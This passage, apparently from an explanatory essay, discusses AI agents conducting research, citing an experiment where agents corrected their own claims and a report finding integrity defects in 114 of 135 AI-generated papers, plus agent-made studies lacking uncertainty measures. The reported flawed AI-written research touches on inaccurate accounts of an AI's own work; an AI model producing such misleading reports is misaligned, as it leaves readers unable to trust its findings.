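*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents wrote 936 studies, mostly by training or probing language models. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours.

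Other AI-written work still contains faults. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. In Bai and colleagues' sample, all 20 agent-made studies and four of the ten human-written repositories failed the check for error bars or other measures of uncertainty.

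None of these studies measures whether claims or checks are speeding up more. The average lag would be a misleading measure of this. If agents publish thousands of minor claims and correct them the same day, the average will fall sharply, even if it still takes just as long for anyone to seriously test the few claims that many people rely on.
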